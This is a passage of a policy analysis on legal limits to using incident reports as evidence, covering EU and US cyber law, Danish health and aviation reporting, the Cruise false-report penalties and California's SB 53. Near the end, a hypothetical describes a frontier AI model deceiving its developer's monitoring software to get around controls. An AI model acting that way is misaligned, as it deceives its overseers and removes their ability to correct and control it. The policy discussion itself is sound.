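Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and it must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Section 43(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets the authority use these notices in fine proceedings against whoever had to give them "only with the consent of the person" concerned, in the English version published by the law firm activeMind.legal. Section 42(4) has a matching rule for criminal proceedings. Berlin's own data protection law covers both in a single clause, according to a translation by the consultancy DATUREX.

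The German authority can still order the company to fix its security, and customers can still sue. The authority can also fine the company based on evidence from an independent source, such as a complaint from a customer who found their password online. German lawyers disagree about derivative use, where the authority reads the notice, inspects the company's servers, finds the missing update and imposes a fine for it. If the law allows such fines, section 43(4) protects the company very little, because inspectors can use the notice to decide where to look.

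It is also unclear how well the rule suits companies. Its drafters evidently had people in mind, since it extends to the notifier's close relatives, but the duty to notify usually falls on an organisation. Germany's Constitutional Court decided in 1997 that companies have no constitutional right against self-incrimination. If section 43(4) covers companies, it gives them more protection than the constitution requires.

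The DSK (2023), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, complained about a related problem in a statement on when companies are liable for fines. It noted that EU law treats GDPR fines as administrative, while German legal tradition treats them as a special kind of criminal law, and argued that this national choice must not make the EU's rules harder to enforce. One could make the same argument against section 43(4), since a company that commits the same violation in another EU country may have no veto over the use of its notice.

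NIS2, the EU's law on network security, offers much less protection. The law, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), applies to organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, and each member state must put it into national law. Article 23(1), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires these organisations to report significant incidents and adds: "The mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability." This stops an authority from treating a company as more culpable because it reported, but doesn't restrict what the authority may do with the report's contents. If the company writes that it put off the update, the authority can apparently quote that admission when it fines the company for poor security, because the fine is for the delay and not the notification.

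NIS2 uses different wording for voluntary reports. Under Article 30, in the text published by Springlex (2022), a voluntary report must not lead to "any additional obligations" that the organisation would not otherwise have had. This could prevent an authority from imposing extra audits because of what it read in the report. The article makes an exception for the investigation and prosecution of crimes. The difference in wording is consistent with the idea that an authority has to offer more for information it can't demand. However, neither article clearly bans the use of a report as evidence.

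The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also protects the report's contents. It will require companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to report serious incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred. The duty had not yet begun in November 2026 because the final rule was still under review at the White House, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Section 681e of the U.S. Code, *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, bars federal, state and local governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting" to CISA to regulate or penalise the company. The ban doesn't apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet that regulator's reporting requirements by filing with CISA,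 so a company that files one report for both may lose some protection. Nobody can sue the company merely for filing, and no court or regulator may accept as evidence the report or any drafts made solely to prepare it. Customers can still sue over the stolen records and demand the company's ordinary emails and logs. Federal officials may also use the report to investigate or prosecute crimes "arising out of a cyber incident", a phrase that mainly suggests crimes by the hackers but doesn't exclude crimes by the company. Since the report can't be evidence, a prosecutor would apparently have to use it as a lead to other evidence, which is derivative use.

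The word "solely" may weaken the American ban in the most serious cases. If hackers post the stolen records online on the day the company reports, regulators can learn about the attack from the news. Large attacks often become public, so the ban probably matters most for smaller incidents and for details that only the company knows, such as the postponed update.

American law gives voluntary reports to CISA the same protection as compulsory ones. This is sensible because a company may not know in the first few days whether an incident is serious enough to require a report. The company can therefore report early without first asking a lawyer which kind of report it is filing.

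### Danish health staff

Denmark protects individuals more fully. Its Act on Patient Safety took effect in January 2004 and requires front-line health staff to report harmful events. According to Anhoej and Pedersen's *The Danish patient safety experience*, the law also requires hospital owners to act on the reports and the national health board to pass on the lessons. Denmark later extended the law from hospitals to other parts of the health service.

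A nurse in Denmark who gives a patient the wrong dose must report it. Under the Danish act, as quoted in English by the Health Foundation, a British charity, the nurse "shall not as a result of such reporting be subjected to" discipline by the employer, action by the health supervisor or criminal penalties in court. The EU aviation regulation gives a mechanic similar protection from the employer and the regulator but leaves criminal law to each country.

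The protection depends on the words "as a result of such reporting". If the patient's family complains, or a doctor notices the dose in the medical record, the authorities can apparently act on that evidence. The wording is harder to apply to derivative use. A supervisor who reads the nurse's report, fetches the medication chart and starts disciplinary proceedings has arguably punished the nurse as a result of the report, but the nurse might struggle to prove that the report prompted the supervisor to look at the chart. Confidentiality helps because, according to *Legislative Regitems of the Danish Reporting System*, slides published by Slovenia's Ministry of Health, nobody may disclose the identity of a health professional who reports. Patients and their relatives may report too, but they don't have to.

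Neither the duty nor the protection gets everyone to report. Hospitals sent in 5,740 reports in the first twelve months. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* describes the system as "non-punitive, but mandatory" and cites an estimate that staff reported only 4% of incidents. Studies have found that reasons for not reporting include tiredness, lack of time and forms that are difficult to use, which a promise not to punish anyone does little to address.

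The Health Foundation contrasts the Danish act with another way to encourage openness. An English public inquiry led by Robert Francis recommended making it a crime to mislead patients or regulators about safety incidents. A country could adopt both, because a law can protect a nurse who honestly reports a dosing error and still punish a colleague who falsifies the chart.

### Silence and false reports

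Most compulsory schemes protect reports and penalise failure to file them. NIS2 uses fines, and for the organisations it classifies as most essential, each country must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The American cyber law enforces reporting mainly by threatening to withdraw the protection. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report an attack, it can ask the company about it, and an answer at that stage still gets the full protection a timely report would have had. If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish the company for contempt if it ignores the subpoena. Under section 681d of the U.S. Code, the director may then pass what the company reveals under subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, who may use it against the company. The section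 sets no fine for failing to file, so a company that doesn't report an attack risks little until CISA asks about it.

False reports usually bring heavier penalties. In 2024, three authorities penalised the robotaxi company Cruise for omitting the worst part of a crash from its account.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form required a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first described it in an update on 3 November.

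The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state, also went 15 days without the full details. Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. The commission asked why it should not pay $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day. Cruise raised its offer to that amount, and the commission accepted the settlement in June 2024, according to Claims Journal (2024). In September Cruise accepted a civil penalty of $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It also had to explain how it would improve its reporting, and it corrected four reports about other, minor crashes.

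Federal prosecutors then charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the offence in November and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the case for three years while the company cooperated and ran a safety compliance program. They gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and for the departure of the employees it had identified as responsible.

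The penalties totaled just over $2.1 million, all for what Cruise failed to tell the authorities rather than for the crash itself. NHTSA kept open a separate investigation into the car's driving system.

Before Cruise filed its first written report, it had given NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. Staff had also tried to show the video in a call that morning, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. NHTSA could therefore have discovered the dragging on the first day, which makes the omission look less like a successful cover-up. But it doesn't excuse the reports. The form expressly asked what happened after the crash, and Cruise left out the dragging again in its second report, after having more than a week to correct the first.

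A rule against using honest reports for punishment would not have excused Cruise either. It might have removed the fear of legal punishment as a reason to leave out the dragging, but the company also had its reputation and permits to protect, and the rule would not have addressed those concerns.

The law can also encourage people to correct a false report. *Criminal Penalties*, a provision of the vehicle safety law in the U.S. Code, sets a prison term of up to 15 years for deliberately misleading the government about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. Offenders avoid this penalty if they didn't know that their false report or silence would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and if they correct it within a reasonable time. This safe harbor did not apply to Cruise because it faced a different charge. Without a rule like this, a manager who discovers a false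 report may decide that correcting it would only prove the offence.

Lawmakers who ban the use of reports as evidence also need an exception for false reports, because the report itself is the best proof of the lie. The federal immunity statute in *Kastigar* has an exception that lets prosecutors use compelled testimony to prove perjury or a false statement. Section 681e of the American cyber law has no such express exception. Read literally, it could prevent prosecutors from showing a jury the false report that a company sent to CISA, though a court might well reject that reading.

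## Do these protections bring in more reports and improve safety?

Reporting has usually increased, sometimes manyfold, after governments protected the people who report. It is harder to show that the protection caused the increase, because governments tend to introduce it along with new duties, forms and staff. There is even less evidence that the protection has prevented accidents.

### An illustrative model

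Suppose an airline discovers that it missed an inspection. It can report the violation or keep quiet, and it cares only about money. Its choice depends on four amounts, with figures that are purely illustrative:

- F, the full penalty for the violation, is $1,000,000.
- p, the chance that the authority finds out if the airline keeps quiet, is 0.1, or 10%.
- c, the cost of reporting, such as staff time and legal advice, is $20,000.
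- r is the penalty the airline pays if it reports.

If an airline has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1,000,000 for a violation it doesn't report, keeping quiet costs it $100,000 on average. Reporting the violation costs $20,000 plus any penalty the airline must still pay. If it must pay the full penalty, reporting costs $1,020,000, so it hides the violation. It reports only if the penalty after reporting is below $80,000.

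Making reporting compulsory may not help much. Suppose the law adds a $1,000,000 fine for not reporting, which the authority can impose only if it discovers the violation. Hiding the violation now has an expected cost of p × $2,000,000, where p is the chance of discovery. Reporting it still costs $1,020,000, so the fine changes the airline's choice only if p exceeds 0.51. At a 10% chance of discovery, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $9.2 million.

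A use restriction alone doesn't give this airline a reason to report either. Suppose the restriction covers derivative use but still allows the full penalty if the evidence comes from an independent source. The airline then faces the same 10% chance of a $1,000,000 penalty whether or not it reports, and reporting costs it another $20,000. But if the restriction is combined with the fine for silence, hiding costs $200,000 on average and reporting costs $120,000, so the airline reports. It would report at any chance of discovery above 2%, compared with 51% under the fine alone.

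| Rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty after reporting | $1,020,000 | $100,000 | Hides |
| Full penalty after reporting, plus a $1,000,000 fine for silence | $1,020,000 | $200,000 | Hides |
| Penalty of $79,000 after reporting | $99,000 | $100,000 | Reports |
| No penalty after reporting | $20,000 | $100,000 | Reports |
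| Use restriction | $120,000 | $100,000 | Hides |
| Use restriction, plus a $1,000,000 fine for silence | $120,000 | $200,000 | Reports |

Derivative use can remove the incentive to report. If inspectors quietly use the report as a lead, and the chance of the full penalty rises from 10% to 30%, reporting costs the airline an average of $320,000, so it stops reporting.

The penalty r also includes any penalties other authorities can impose because of the report, and c includes any lawsuits that result from it. Even if the FAA promises not to fine an airline, the airline may still not report a problem if it expects passengers to sue.

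Real people and companies have motives besides money. A pilot may report a mistake to NASA because another crew could make the same one. A use restriction may be enough for someone who already wants to report, because it removes a reason not to.

### A smaller penalty instead of none

The airline does best when r = 0, meaning it can report a violation without penalty, but that weakens its reason to avoid the violation. Suppose skipping an inspection saves the airline $50,000. If it would have to hide the missed inspection, it expects to lose $100,000, so it does the inspection. If it can report without penalty, it loses only $20,000, so it skips the inspection.

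One way around this, proposed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), is to charge those who report a penalty equal to, or slightly below, the average penalty they would face if they hid the violation. In the airline's case that average is $100,000. Reporting also costs the airline $20,000, which the paper's basic model leaves out, so the penalty should be just under $80,000. The airline then reports, but the violation costs it almost exactly as much as before.

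The authority also saves money because it examines fewer firms. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the authority examines one firm in ten. Without reporting, it carries out 100 examinations, catches about 20 violators and collects $20 million. If violators can instead report and pay $100,000 each (ignoring the cost of reporting), all 200 come forward and the authority still collects $20 million. It then examines one in ten of the other 800 firms, or 80 in total. It has to keep examining firms that don't report, because otherwise violators would have no reason to come forward.

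Processing so many payments also costs money. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, when the chance of examination is one in ten, the authority saves money only if an examination costs more than nine times as much as handling a payment. They also point out that self-reporting saves little where officers must stand watch anyway, as traffic police do. The same probably applies to altitude deviations that software already flags.

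In practice, the authority doesn't know each firm's chance of discovery. A firm with only a 2% chance expects to lose $20,000 by hiding, so if reporting costs $20,000, it has no reason to report even if firms that report face no penalty. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some people stay silent. Others underestimate the risk or don't know that they have broken a rule. Kaplow and Shavell also think that many laws reduce the penalty for reporting violators too little, even when violators have a good chance of escaping punishment.

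Their aim is cheaper law enforcement, whereas aviation authorities mainly want to know what went wrong. It may be worth giving up some deterrence for a report that helps other airlines avoid a crash. Waiving a penalty weakens deterrence more when an airline can weigh the savings from a skipped inspection against a fine than when a mechanic simply forgets to check a wheel nut.

Lawyers disagree about whether punishment prevents that kind of mistake. GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, quotes both sides in its guide to just culture. The American Law Institute argued in 1962 that the prospect of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". Two legal scholars, Robinson and Grall, replied in 1983 that someone who is unaware of a risk is arguably "neither blameworthy nor deterrable". Both could be right, since a mechanic who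 fears punishment may make a habit of using the task card but still forget a step. Even so, the model suggests that full protection does less harm when it covers individual slips than when it covers company decisions that save money.

### Do more reports come in?

Reports rose most sharply in Denmark. Air traffic controllers there filed about 15 in the year before a new law took effect and 980 in the year after, according to GAIN Working Group E.

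*Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper by Denmark's government for an international conference, dates the country's law to August 2001. The law required aviation staff to report safety events and, at the same time, made it illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports and barred prosecution on the basis of a report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) adds that the law ruled out discipline. Controllers had to report within 72 hours to qualify for protection, which did not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

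Fear had been a problem before the new law. According to SKYbrary, controllers had kept quiet when aircraft came too close together, especially when they themselves were partly to blame. During briefings on the law, they asked about confidentiality and punishment.

But the controllers also had new reasons to report besides immunity. They now risked a fine for not reporting. Pilots had to report too, so a controller who hid a mistake was more likely to be exposed. If a pilot reported the controller's mistake, the controller kept the protection only by reporting it as well. In the model, the law lowered r, raised p and added a fine for not reporting.

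Managers at Naviair, the company that employs the controllers, also wrote to every controller to explain the system. The company set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who told the controllers who filed reports what they had found. The list of events that controllers had to report included equipment failures and small departures from procedure. Any of these could have increased the number of reports.

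The increase was much smaller among pilots, who had already been filing reports under an older system. The Danish government says that flight reports rose by more than 75%. Even this may overstate the improvement, because reporting had fallen sharply a few years earlier. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director at the Danish aviation regulator, explains that in 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal what was in the reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If flight reports fell by the same proportion and stayed there until 2001, a 75% rise would still have left them below their 1996 level.

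The collapse is some evidence that secrecy matters, although it too lacks a comparison group. The fall in Dutch reporting during the Schiphol prosecution also suggests that secrecy matters. In both cases, people may have reacted to a loss of trust as much as to a change in their legal risk.

Denmark's increase also lasted. According to Christensen, the regulator received an average of about 3,700 reports a year from all parts of aviation between the start of the new system and March 2007. The whole package therefore seems to have worked, but these figures don't show how much of the increase would have happened with the reporting duty alone, or with better briefings and no immunity.

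The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) used a better method, an interrupted time series, which allows for trends that were already under way. The Commission's consultants used reports from 2009 to 2015, along with data such as traffic levels, to forecast how many reports Europe would have received without the regulation, and then compared the forecast with the actual numbers. Reports grew from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, well above the forecast, so traffic growth alone doesn't explain the rise.

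The method can't separate the effect of protection from the effects of other changes the regulation made at the same time. The regulation widened the list of events that people must report, and Belgium's air traffic company, skeyes, partly attributes a 62% increase in its reports between 2015 and 2016 to that longer list. The regulation also required more organisations to set up reporting systems, including some that had never had one.

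The Commission couldn't count voluntary reports, because most member states don't distinguish them from compulsory ones in their databases. One might expect protection to affect voluntary reports most clearly, since nobody has to file them. Comparing the 11 countries that had failed to designate a body for just culture complaints with the rest might not reveal much either, because awareness of these bodies was low in general. Only 4 of 31 participants in an aviation industry workshop knew that their country had one.

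Reporting in the United States has grown without a comparable change in the law. NASA has received 2.3 million reports over 50 years, an average of fewer than 4,000 a month, but it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. The FAA has offered broadly the same waiver since 1979, so something else must explain most of the growth since then. One likely cause is that other programs now send NASA copies of their reports.

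The Air Traffic Safety Action Program is a version of the pilots' action program for controllers. Controllers had long been able to report to NASA in confidence, but few did. The new program came with an agreement between the FAA, which employs most US controllers, and their union. NASA began processing copies of the program's reports in November 2009, and controllers' share of all reports NASA received rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to Flight Safety Foundation. This may be the best American evidence that protection by an employer matters, since controllers already had a confidential place to report. But the program also gave them a new and perhaps more convenient way to report.

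Reports can also rise when the legal risk seems to be getting worse. Swiss incident reports have increased since 2019, despite the controller's conviction that year. Swissinfo's *Significantly more civil aviation incidents logged in Switzerland* attributes the increase to a better reporting culture and the recovery of traffic after the pandemic. The figures cover all of civil aviation, so reports from controllers could have fallen while the total rose. A single national total is therefore a poor test of a legal rule.

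The number of reports is hard to interpret because it depends on both the number of events and the share that people report. If events fall by 20% and the share reported doubles, reports rise by 60%. If the share instead stays the same, reports fall by 20%, which might look like a loss of trust.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation's reporting program for US charter operators received 210 reports in January 2025 but only 146 in June. The foundation said the drop could reflect, among other things, the end of winter weather, safer flying or better training, but warned that employees might be participating less. Lower participation is more likely, according to AIN (2025), because other programs were still receiving many reports.

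A better test would compare reports with an independent record of events, such as routine flight data, which could show mistakes like descending too fast. Suppose crews reported 5% of the fast descents in the data before their airline adopted a new protection and 15% afterward, while the share at similar airlines stayed at 5%. That would be much stronger evidence that the protection increased reporting than a rise in the total number of reports, especially if the airline had not changed its forms or reporting duties at the same time.

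### Are the reports more serious or informative?

Most of Denmark's additional reports seem to have concerned minor events. In the first year of the new system, controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, up from 15 the year before. Reports of these more serious events about tripled, while reports of all kinds rose about 65-fold. Losses of separation made up roughly 5% of the new total.

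The tripling of serious reports was still a large improvement, and it is probably the best single measure of what the Danish law achieved among controllers. Controllers have most reason to hide these events. A loss of separation also has a fairly fixed definition, so the number depends less on how broadly the authorities define a safety event.

Reports of minor events can be valuable too, especially if many describe the same problem. When Danish officials analysed their reports, they found many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway without permission. The regulator and the air traffic company then concentrated on that danger.

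The Commission found that reports across Europe were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation. But it measured completeness by how often people filled in the required fields, and someone can fill in every field without explaining why a mechanic forgot a wheel nut. Some organisations also complained that certain fields weren't relevant to them and created extra work.

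Those who receive the reports thought more highly of them than those who file them. National authorities told the Commission that the reports had improved and gave them an adequate picture of safety risks. Industry organisations and associations said that people still didn't report everything. In an online survey, 45 of the 71 people who answered a question on this thought that Europe was collecting reports of all dangerous events. But authorities were the largest group in the survey, with 34 of the 99 responses, and they had reason to think well of a system they helped to run.

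*Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that NASA officials found controllers' accounts significantly more candid and detailed after NASA began receiving copies from the American controllers' program. The officials were well placed to judge because they had read controllers' reports for decades, but this was their impression, and they did not make a blind comparison of old and new reports.

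Companies may need more than a promise of no fine to produce informative reports. *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, examined the voluntary disclosure program for airlines and found that the FAA had become better at making sure disclosures met its requirements. But the FAA often didn't know the root causes of the problems airlines disclosed, partly because it didn't require airlines to identify or document them. An airline could therefore avoid a fine by admitting that it had missed an inspection, without explaining why its system allowed this. The FAA now asks for up to five root causes, which addresses that gap at least on paper.

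### Does anyone act on the reports?

Reports can prevent accidents only if someone uses them. In Europe, the extra reports seem to have left less time for this. National authorities told the European Commission that the work of collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. In its evaluation, the Commission concluded that analysis and follow-up had not noticeably improved, and blamed a lack of resources rather than the wording of the law.

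Fewer than half of the participants in the industry workshop said their analyses had led to preventive or corrective action, though almost all had used them for other purposes, such as training. The people who file reports often don't hear what happens next. When the Commission asked 25 industry representatives whether it was clear what the authorities did with reports, 23 said it was not very clear or not clear at all.

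This could eventually reduce reporting, even where the law protects people who report. According to Christensen, people's willingness to report depends on what they expect to gain, whether they fear the consequences, whether they know about the system, and whether they find it easy to use. Legal protection affects only the fear, so a mechanic who has reported the same broken light three times and seen no repair may still not bother with a fourth report.

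US auditors have repeatedly found that the FAA did too little with the reports it received. In 2009 they examined the Aviation Safety Action Program, which protects airline employees who file reports, after an FAA inspector complained that it had accepted a report about a fatal accident (DOT Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits*, 2009). The auditors thought the program could be valuable but said the FAA's guidance allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009). They also wanted the FAA to make clear that the program was not an amnesty.

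The controllers' program drew similar criticism. In an audit released in July 2012, the inspector general found that it needed significant improvements before it could effectively identify hazards and produce useful recommendations. According to Safety+Health's *OIG*, the auditors also warned that the program made it harder for the FAA to discipline or remove unsafe staff who had reported their part in a serious crash. The program brought in many more reports, which NASA found more candid, but auditors doubted that the FAA could learn enough from them.

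The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015) audited a separate program that lets airlines disclose violations of the rules on hazardous materials, such as flammable cargo. The office found that the FAA lacked the controls to make sure airlines had fixed the problems they disclosed. It also found that the FAA was missing chances to combine disclosures with inspection results, so the agency could overlook patterns that were visible only in the combined data.

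These audits examined how the FAA managed its programs, so they can't be used to estimate how many violations airlines would have disclosed without protection. They do help in judging whether the protection does more good than harm. In the illustrative model, a promise of no penalty lowers the penalty an airline expects for a violation. The public benefits in return only if the authority learns from the report or makes sure that the airline fixes the problem, which the FAA failed to do in the Southwest case.

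### Are there fewer accidents?

In Denmark, one hazard became less common after reports revealed it. In autumn 2002 the regulator began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. It found that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. According to Christensen's figures for Danish private aviation, there were 23 incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

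The figures fit a campaign that first encouraged people to report incursions and then made incursions rarer. Reports could also have fallen because people grew tired of filing them, but Denmark's overall reporting doesn't seem to have collapsed in those years. The numbers are small, though, and an unusually bad year like 2003 is often followed by better ones even without a campaign. The figures also count incursions, most of which hurt nobody, so they can't show how many accidents the campaign prevented.

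Across Europe, the Commission reported that the accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterward. Its consultants forecast that without the regulation the rate would have stayed roughly constant after the third quarter of 2015, which would imply a very large effect for a law about reporting.

The forecast is hard to believe. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), the accident rate had been falling continuously since 2014, but the regulation did not apply until November 2015. Aircraft, training and air traffic systems were also changing. The Commission acknowledged that it would be extremely difficult to isolate the effect of reporting because the parts of the aviation safety system are so closely linked.

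In its evaluation, the Commission found that "no firm conclusions can be drawn" about whether the regulation had helped to reduce accidents, but also concluded that it had contributed "to some extent". The first conclusion is better supported. More reports may well have helped, but the Commission inferred this because reports rose and accidents fell. It did not identify particular accidents that Europe avoided.

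Measures of safety can also improve without more reporting. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, said an independent study had found that every aspect of air traffic safety except incident reporting and data sharing improved in the years after two fatal collisions in 2001 and 2002. According to FlightGlobal, one of Eurocontrol's directors blamed the poor reporting on the lack of just culture protection in most European countries. Much of the improvement was in compliance with safety rules, which doesn't prove that flights became safer.

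Accidents are also too rare to show whether a particular airline's program works. At 1.3 accidents per million flights, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would average about one accident every eight years. Even if a program halved the risk, the effect might take decades to show up in the airline's accident record.

In its anniversary newsletter, NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable". It instead cites the more than 8,150 safety alerts it has sent, about one for every 280 reports, and says that reports contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation and other distractions in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. These examples, like the changes to the Teterboro chart and the markings in Los Angeles, make it plausible that reports prevent some accidents. They can't show how many of those reports NASA would have received without the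 FAA's promises.

The Commission also estimated the regulation's costs, at about €15.3 million for the industry in 2018 and about €7.7 million a year for national authorities. It put the benefits for 2015 to 2019 at €66.48 million, or 1.14 times the costs. The Commission described this as "considerably more benefits than costs", but if it overestimated the benefits by as little as 15%, the EU regulation cost more than it gained. An error of that size seems quite possible, given how much uncertainty there is about accidents.

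## Do the AI reporting laws already passed limit how reports are used?

The AI reporting laws already passed hardly limit how reports are used. California and New York keep AI incident reports secret from the public, but neither state seems to stop its attorney general from using a report to seek a penalty against the company that filed it. Employees who expose dangers or violations at their company get much stronger protection, at least in California.

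The first of these laws was California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy.

Suppose a large AI company uses its newest model to help run its own computer systems. The company has promised in its published safety framework that staff will check the model's activity every day. An engineer lets the checks lapse for three weeks. During that time, the model deceives the company's monitoring software to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company discovers this on a Monday.

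### What must the company tell California?

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
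- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and the way it does so demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

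The company in the example must report because of the deception, which is the only part of the definition that covers near misses. In aviation, by contrast, most reports to NASA concern events that hurt nobody.

The company must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

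The report can be brief. The company must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company doesn't have to explain the cause, so it could leave out the three weeks of missed checks. But by giving the reasons the event qualifies, it admits that its model subverted its controls and made a catastrophe more likely. If the company learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

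Developers may also report incidents involving less powerful models, and SB 53 encourages them to. It offers them nothing extra for doing so.

### Secret from the public, open to the enforcer

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so the Office of Emergency Services can refuse a journalist's request for a company's report. The Legislature justified the exemption in the bill by saying that publishing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention encouraging companies to be frank, which is the concern behind the FAA's Part 193.

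The exemption covers reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". If the company gives a 24-hour warning to the police instead, the exemption doesn't seem to cover it, although another might.

SB 53 lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but they don't have to consider whether the recipient might punish the company. Unlike Part 193, SB 53 does not require the recipient to promise confidentiality.

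The Attorney General is also the only official who can sue for penalties under SB 53. No clause in Section 22757.13, which sets out the reporting system, or in the rest of the act bars the Attorney General from quoting the report in court or using it to find other evidence. Under a separate clause, the duties in SB 53 "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured person could still sue the company. That person could also ask a court to make the company hand over its own copy of the report, because the public-records exemption applies only to government agencies and SB 53 creates no evidentiary privilege.

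A future federal reporting rule might offer a way around these gaps. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule instead of SB 53's reporting requirements if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule doesn't have to require companies to send reports to California. If it limited how officials could use reports, a company might satisfy California's law without giving California anything to use against it.

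### What could the report cost the company?

A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to failing to report an incident, failing to publish or submit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to comply with the developer's own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them.

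SB 53 sets no penalty for the incident itself, so a developer that kept every commitment in its framework owes nothing under this law even if its model causes harm. The company in the example broke its commitment. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, point out that the commitments in a framework are legally binding. After reading the report, the Attorney General could demand the company's records, find the missed checks and seek a penalty for each lapse. SB 53 permits this derivative use.

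The report could also contradict an earlier statement by the company. Every three months or so, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If the last summary described the daily checks as working, the Attorney General might call that summary misleading. The company would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

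These rules give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises "regular" checks is harder to penalise than one that promises daily checks, and its incident reports are less likely to prove a violation.

California's maximum penalties happen to match the row of the illustrative model that combines a full penalty with a fine for silence. At those penalty levels, a company would report only if it thought the state had more than a 51% chance of finding out. Other concerns probably matter more in practice, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the company may worry much more about lawsuits, its customers and what its own employees might disclose.

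### The person who speaks up and the person who made the mistake

SB 53 gives special protection to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose a member of the company's risk team tells the Attorney General about the missed checks. The company may not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection covers reports to a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

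The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own reports, is not on this list. An employee who reported a concern there would have to rely on an older provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects all employees in California who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. It apparently would not protect someone who reported a danger that broke no law.

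If the company fires the employee, the employee has to show only that the disclosure probably contributed to the decision. The company then bears the burden of proof, much as prosecutors do under *Kastigar*. It has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons unconnected with the disclosure.

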